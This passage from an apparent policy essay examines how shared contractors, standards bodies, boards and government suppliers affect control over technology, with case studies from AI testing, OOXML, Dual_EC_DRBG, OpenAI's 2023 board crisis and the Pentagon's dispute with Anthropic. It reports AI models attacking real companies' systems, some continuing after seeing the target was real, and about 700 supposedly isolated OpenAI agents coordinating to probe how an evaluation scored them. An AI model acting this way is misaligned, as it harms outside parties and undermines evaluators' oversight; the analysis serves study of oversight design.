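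Irregular builds artificial networks where a model can practise hacking without harming anyone. An error left some of these networks connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Google's Gemini reached three companies' systems this way in May. Meta's model reached one outside service, and OpenAI's reached an outside website.

Anthropic's incidents also involved Irregular, and Anthropic attributed them to a "misunderstanding" with the contractor, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents across six of them. An auditor who inspected 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six.

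The four developers were formally separate and fierce competitors, but one mistake at a company with about 45 employees affected them all. A list of developers would not have shown this shared dependence, and Google's practice of not naming its testers made it even harder to see.

Suppose that a contractor has a 10 percent chance of making such an error in a year. If four developers share one contractor, the chance that the error affects all of them is 10 percent. If each has its own contractor and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected rises to 34 percent, but the chance that all four are affected falls to 0.01 percent. Simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones if developers are supposed to protect the public from each other's mistakes.

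Sharing a contractor also had the advantage that one developer's discovery could reach the others. Irregular told CNBC that Anthropic had raised the problem first, according to Antena 3. Irregular then informed the other developers in late July, which is how Meta learned of its own incident. If the four developers had used separate contractors, the warning might not have spread. This benefit depended on Irregular's willingness to tell its clients, and the public found out later. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta in early August, and Google in mid-September.

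Irregular was the only organisation that knew about all the cases, and it had good commercial reasons to say little. In early August it declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. On 14 August it published an account of the error that didn't give the total number of incidents, and a computer scientist at the University of Surrey accused it of "marketing spin". An accounting-style board could have required Irregular to disclose the total.

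The Illinois law would probably not have helped. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which in the senate's text are mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage, or deception by a model that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that exposed a company's data would not normally qualify. The duty also falls on the developer, not the contractor.

Nobody has suggested that anyone captured Irregular, and the incidents are evidence only of a common cause. But a party that controlled this one small contractor could have influenced security tests at four frontier developers at once, for example by making one developer's model look safer than another's.

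The shared error also explains only part of what happened. It gave the models internet access, but Irregular's chief executive told The Indian Express that the models then made the situation worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. According to The Blaze, some of Anthropic's models continued after seeing evidence that their target was real. A better contractor would have prevented the damage without changing the models' behaviour.

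OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. They may have been satisfied with its repairs, or they may have had no other suitable contractor. An AI specialist quoted by CNBC called Irregular one of the few organisations able to do such tests at the highest level. If clients can't leave a contractor after it makes a serious mistake, it has some power over them, but it still depends on them for money and access to their models.

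### Outside reports on the Hugging Face attack

A different incident shows that outside bodies can publish damaging facts about a developer that has given them access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, during a cyber evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on the break-in on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

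METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. The findings embarrassed OpenAI because they showed that it had failed to keep the agents apart.

The reports are better evidence of independence than a favourable review, because an evaluator that only wanted to please OpenAI would have published something milder. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, before anyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI was already under public pressure to explain its part in it. Refusing the evaluators access might have looked worse for OpenAI than a harsh report. The case therefore can't show what METR or Redwood could have published about an incident that only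 OpenAI knew about.

One report is also weak evidence of how evaluators usually behave. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that evaluators always publish unwelcome findings and that they do so half the time. One report with unwelcome findings should raise their confidence in the first view from 50 to 67 percent. Five independent reports of this kind would raise it to 97 percent, but only if nobody had selected them for their unwelcome findings.

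Published reports are a biased sample, because a developer can refuse access to an evaluator it expects to be harsh, and a confidentiality clause can keep a bad result private. The Irregular incidents are also hard to generalize from. They show that one contractor's error can affect four developers, but outsiders don't know how many other contractors serve several developers, or how many of their errors went unnoticed.

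A public register could fill part of this gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors specify their questions and criteria before they see any results, as many scientists do. If evaluators also had to register the developer, the contractor and the source of payment at the start of each evaluation, researchers could count the evaluations that never led to a report. They could also see which developers depended on the same contractor without waiting for an accident to reveal it.

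## Case reports on attempts to control a standard or a developer

In four disputes, one party tried to get its way with organisations or people who were free to refuse. Two concerned technical standards and predate today's AI companies, and the other two concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the evaluators' troubles in 2026 came from a party trying to take control.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

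Software buyers, especially governments, often prefer file formats approved by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2006 ISO approved the OpenDocument Format (ODF), a competitor to Microsoft's formats. Google (2007), which supported ODF, reported the vote as 23 to 0. Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML). As models of forum shopping would predict, it went first to Ecma, an industry body, which adopted OOXML and submitted it to ISO's fast track.

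*Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (Cover Pages, 2007) reports that national standards bodies from 104 countries could vote on OOXML, and that 41 of them were participating members of the responsible committee. To pass, OOXML needed at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be positive and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be negative, so no country had a veto.

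In September 2007, OOXML failed both tests for approval, which required positive votes from at least two-thirds of participating members and allowed no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. Only 53 percent of participating members' votes were positive, and 26 percent of all votes were negative, according to Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. Microsoft stressed in its press release, *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007), that 51 members, or 74 percent, had voted yes. These figures imply 69 votes, 18 of them negative, so OOXML would have met the second test if one member had switched from no to yes. To meet the first, it needed five more yes votes from participating members, who had split 17 to 15.

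Eleven countries had become participating members shortly before the ballot, and nine of them voted yes. Support among the other participating members was 8 out of 22, or 36 percent. Leenaars wondered in *ooXML*, a message he sent to an Internet Society mailing list that month, how many more countries would join before the next stage in February. The timing looks suspicious but does not prove that Microsoft recruited the new members, who may have had their own reasons to want a say in a format their offices used.

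The evidence from Sweden is firmer. A Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes, and around 20 companies joined just before the vote. Microsoft admitted the offer and called it a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the result, officially because someone had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

ISO's rules gave OOXML a second chance. The national bodies had sent in 3,500 comments, which organisers reduced to just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, according to ISO (2008). With eight-hour days, that left less than two and a half minutes for each issue. Delegates discussed the issues that members considered most important and settled most of the others by a vote without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes.

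This time OOXML passed, with only 10 of 71 countries voting no, according to Linux Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard*. Microsoft's figure of 86 percent support and ISO's figure of 75 percent are both correct, though the magazine saw a conflict between them. Microsoft counted all the votes cast, while ISO counted only those of participating members, who split 24 to 8. Seven participating members, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had changed from no to yes. Without the eleven late joiners, OOXML would still have passed, by 16 votes to 6. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO rejected the appeals.

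The late joiners did not decide either vote. Packing a committee is an inefficient way to win under a two-thirds rule, because each no vote offsets two yes votes. In 2007 Microsoft's side would have needed 13 more members voting yes, but only five members switching from no to yes. Microsoft could seek those switches in many countries at once, which few of its opponents could afford to do.

Having many voters delayed OOXML by about seven months and forced changes to the text, but it did not stop Microsoft from getting the standard approved. Whether Microsoft captured ISO is harder to say, since some countries may have changed their votes because the company had answered their objections. Norway's standards body, however, switched to yes even though most of its own technical committee objected. A few officials could therefore decide a country's vote. Today's AI standards committees may have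 the same weakness because they also vote by country.

### A random-number standard with a possible back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating them. Three bodies, each deciding separately, could have kept it out of their standards: a committee of the American National Standards Institute that wrote rules for banks, ISO, and NIST, the US government's standards agency. A company selling to the US government needed only NIST's approval, and NIST's 2006 standard let the company choose among four generators.

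The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, promoted Dual_EC_DRBG at all three standards bodies. The NSA and NIST jointly wrote the American committee's standard and NIST's own, and the NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, according to slides by NIST (2014). At ISO, the NSA became the sole editor after lobbying the Canadian delegation, according to a classified memo that the New York Times quoted in 2013.

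The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. It releases most of the point sQ as output and derives the next secret number from sP. Normally nobody can work back from sQ to s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

and that person can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, which leaves 65,536 possibilities to try, a trivial number for a computer.

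Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the cryptography company Certicom described this trick in a patent application in January 2005, more than a year before NIST published its standard. In 2006, academic cryptographers found a separate fault, a slight bias in the output. In August 2007, two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the back door at a cryptography conference, and their warning attracted the most attention. They could not tell whether anyone knew d.

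NIST kept the method in its standard for another six years. NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reviewed the decision in 2014. The committee's experts blamed "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses", according to a NIST release, and found that NIST had included the method despite knowing of the community's concerns. Federal law directs NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA, but NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's advice. The committee's report recommended that NIST have enough expertise of its own to reject such advice when necessary.

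The NSA was therefore a common cause of all three approvals, so adding a fourth standards body that also trusted the agency would have made almost no difference.

In September 2013, news reports on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the back door was deliberate. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows d. According to a timetable by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, NIST told people that month to stop using the method and began a review. It later removed the method from the standard.

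Engineers were free to choose among generators, and most chose faster ones, which limited the damage. But Threatpost reported that RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its software library. The cryptographer Ron Rivest, one of the reviewers, thought the harm to users might be small but the harm to NIST's credibility was considerable. People other than its creator can also take over a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that part of the alteration was a new value of Q.

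Fragmentation helped people find the flaw, because researchers outside the standards bodies were free to look for it and publish, but they had no power to remove it. ISO's members were more suspicious afterwards, and delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck. An ISO committee rejected both ciphers in 2018, but a different ISO committee adopted them that year for use in radio tags.

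### OpenAI's board and an alternative employer

In November 2023, six directors of a non-profit controlled OpenAI: its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat, and employees had no vote, but Microsoft could still withhold money and computing power, and employees could leave.

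On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Brockman resigned in protest. On 20 November, Microsoft offered both men jobs in a new AI research group and said that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

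The board gave in on the night of 21 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but depended on the people who built OpenAI's models. Resource dependence theory would predict his reinstatement once those people had somewhere else to go. Microsoft was an unusually good alternative because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so staff could have resumed their work there with much less disruption than at a smaller company. Many of them also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

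People disagree about which side was trying to capture OpenAI. Altman's critics say investors and staff overruled a board whose duty was to the public, while his supporters say four directors nearly destroyed the company without explaining why. A law firm that investigated for the new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

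The board had less control because employees could go to a second employer. The same would have been true if the board had been captured, for example if four directors had wanted to sell the technology to a dictator. Employees who can leave are a check on whoever runs a company, and that check can serve good or bad purposes.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public-benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because it can still appoint and remove the directors. Its safety committee can halt a model's release.

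The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of these terms and can enforce them, so OpenAI now has outside oversight with legal force, which it lacked in 2023. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two boards are unlikely to check each other much. The restructuring also does not make it harder for employees to leave, so a future board that dismissed a popular chief executive could face the same threat, and more developers now compete to hire OpenAI's staff.

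### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. The department could choose its suppliers, each supplier could refuse its terms, and courts could strike down its unlawful actions. But the department needed only one willing supplier for each task, just as anyone free to choose their own overseer needs only one who will agree.

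The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had applied throughout Anthropic's work for the department, which had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

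On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, met Anthropic's executives. He praised Claude but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the two limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

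Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The government had a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, also warned that it could build hidden restrictions into a model that the department could not inspect. Anthropic acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two limits were contractual, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the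 department did with a deployed model.

### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws required different procedures. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings it could not see. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

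In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not on its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

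The majority also said that it did not disagree with the Californian ruling, which concerned a different law. Still, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government "only had to win once". If each case had been a coin toss, the government would have had a 75% chance of keeping at least one designation. Access to two courts can therefore put a company at a disadvantage if the government also has two laws to use against it.

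The surviving designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

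The two sides still disagree about what the dispute was over. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much wider than the two described by the Californian court, and the government did not dispute the court's account of the facts.

### What rival developers agreed to

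OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May 2026 the department had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, in its classified systems.

These companies may not have accepted everything that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as strong as they sound, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had rejected from Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards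 as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, and OpenAI has an equally clear interest in making its limits sound strict. Settling the matter would require comparing the contracts and finding out how the department uses the models.

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Trade associations that represent many technology companies also filed in its support. The department still found other suppliers.

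### Two readings of the refusal

Anthropic refused the US government and survived, and one reading is that it could do so because the field had several developers. Its contract with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 13 hours of the company's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. In October it announced a new discount agreement for civilian agencies and said that about 500 American public bodies used Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. It went public in November.

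Anthropic owed its survival to a court and to its many commercial customers at least as much as to the existence of other developers. Hegseth's original order could have done far more damage than the loss of a contract. Google sells AI to the department and also rents Anthropic the chips it needs. If Google had obeyed the order literally, it would have had to stop renting them. The large cloud companies that Anthropic depends on all sell to the government, so a single order could have threatened most of its computing power at once. Judge Lin suspended the order after a month and later ruled that the law did not authorise it.

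The government also had other ways to apply pressure. Harris and Cho report that it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later. No public evidence connects the controls to the dispute.

Rivals may have helped Anthropic indirectly. A government that depends on a single AI project has to either accept its refusal or force it to comply, and Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic. Once other companies could do the work, he had less reason to do so. This gives some support to the case for having several AI projects, but nobody can know what he would have done without alternatives.

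On the other reading, the government could get around the refusal because there were several developers. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned his other vendors, and the agreements that followed support it. If eight companies could provide something dangerous that a government wants, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is only about 17 percent.

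Both readings are right, because having several developers makes it easier for one company to keep its principles but harder for those principles to restrain a government. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, since the department replaced Anthropic within months, whereas Anthropic's survival had several causes. But the department may have accepted similar limits from OpenAI, in which case it avoided Anthropic more than it avoided the limits.

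Because a government can find another supplier, no single company can veto its military policy. People who trust elected officials more than executives will welcome this, but those who fear an abusive government will want a limit that applies to every supplier, which would take a law or an agreement among all the capable developers. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

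### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who could refuse | How refusals combined | What one party tried | Outcome | Did fragmentation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOXML | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Microsoft sought approval for its own format | Rejected in 2007, approved in 2008 | It delayed approval and changed the text |
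| Dual_EC_DRBG | Three standards bodies, and companies choosing a generator | Each body decided alone | The NSA supplied a method with a possible back door | All three adopted it, and NIST withdrew its approval after leaks | Not in the approvals, but outsiders found the flaw and many users chose other methods |
| OpenAI | The board, the staff and Microsoft | A majority of directors could dismiss, but staff could leave together | The board tried to remove the chief executive | Altman returned and three directors left | It helped the staff and weakened the board |
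| Anthropic | AI suppliers and two courts | The department needed one willing supplier and one valid designation | The department tried to remove two limits on use | Anthropic survived but lost its military work | It made refusing less costly and also less effective |

The number of formal decision-makers did not predict who would win in any of the four cases. Microsoft faced dozens of voters and won. The NSA faced three standards bodies that all relied on it. OpenAI's board was a single body with clear legal authority, and it lost to people who had no vote. The ease of replacing whoever refused was a better predictor in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Altman's supporters could replace OpenAI with Microsoft, and the department could replace Anthropic with its competitors.

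### How far four chosen cases can support a general claim

These disputes, like the incidents among AI evaluators, can prove that something happens but not how often. The Dual_EC_DRBG case shows that several separate standards bodies can all approve a design with a suspected back door, and the OpenAI case shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be impossible to use.

These four cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they are a poor sample. Suppose fragmentation defeats 80 percent of attempts at control, but successful attempts are five times as likely to become public. Fragmentation would then have worked in only 44 percent of the known cases. The known cases could also overstate how well fragmentation works, if those who gain control keep it secret. Without Snowden's disclosures, the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG might have stayed among specialists.

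None of the cases has a proper comparison either, because nobody can rerun the ISO ballot with ten countries instead of dozens, or the Pentagon's dispute with only one AI company in the field. The cases are also not fully independent. Microsoft played a leading part in two and its employees exposed the flaw in a third, and American defence agencies sought control in two.

The two older cases also differ from AI oversight in how easily outsiders could find a problem and whether it could be undone. Anyone with the right training could study the published design of Dual_EC_DRBG, but outsiders cannot examine a closed AI model in the same way, so a hidden loyalty might be harder to find. People could keep using ODF after ISO approved OOXML, and NIST could withdraw a bad standard, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. For AI, it therefore matters more whether fragmentation prevents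 a bad approval than whether it helps people discover one later.
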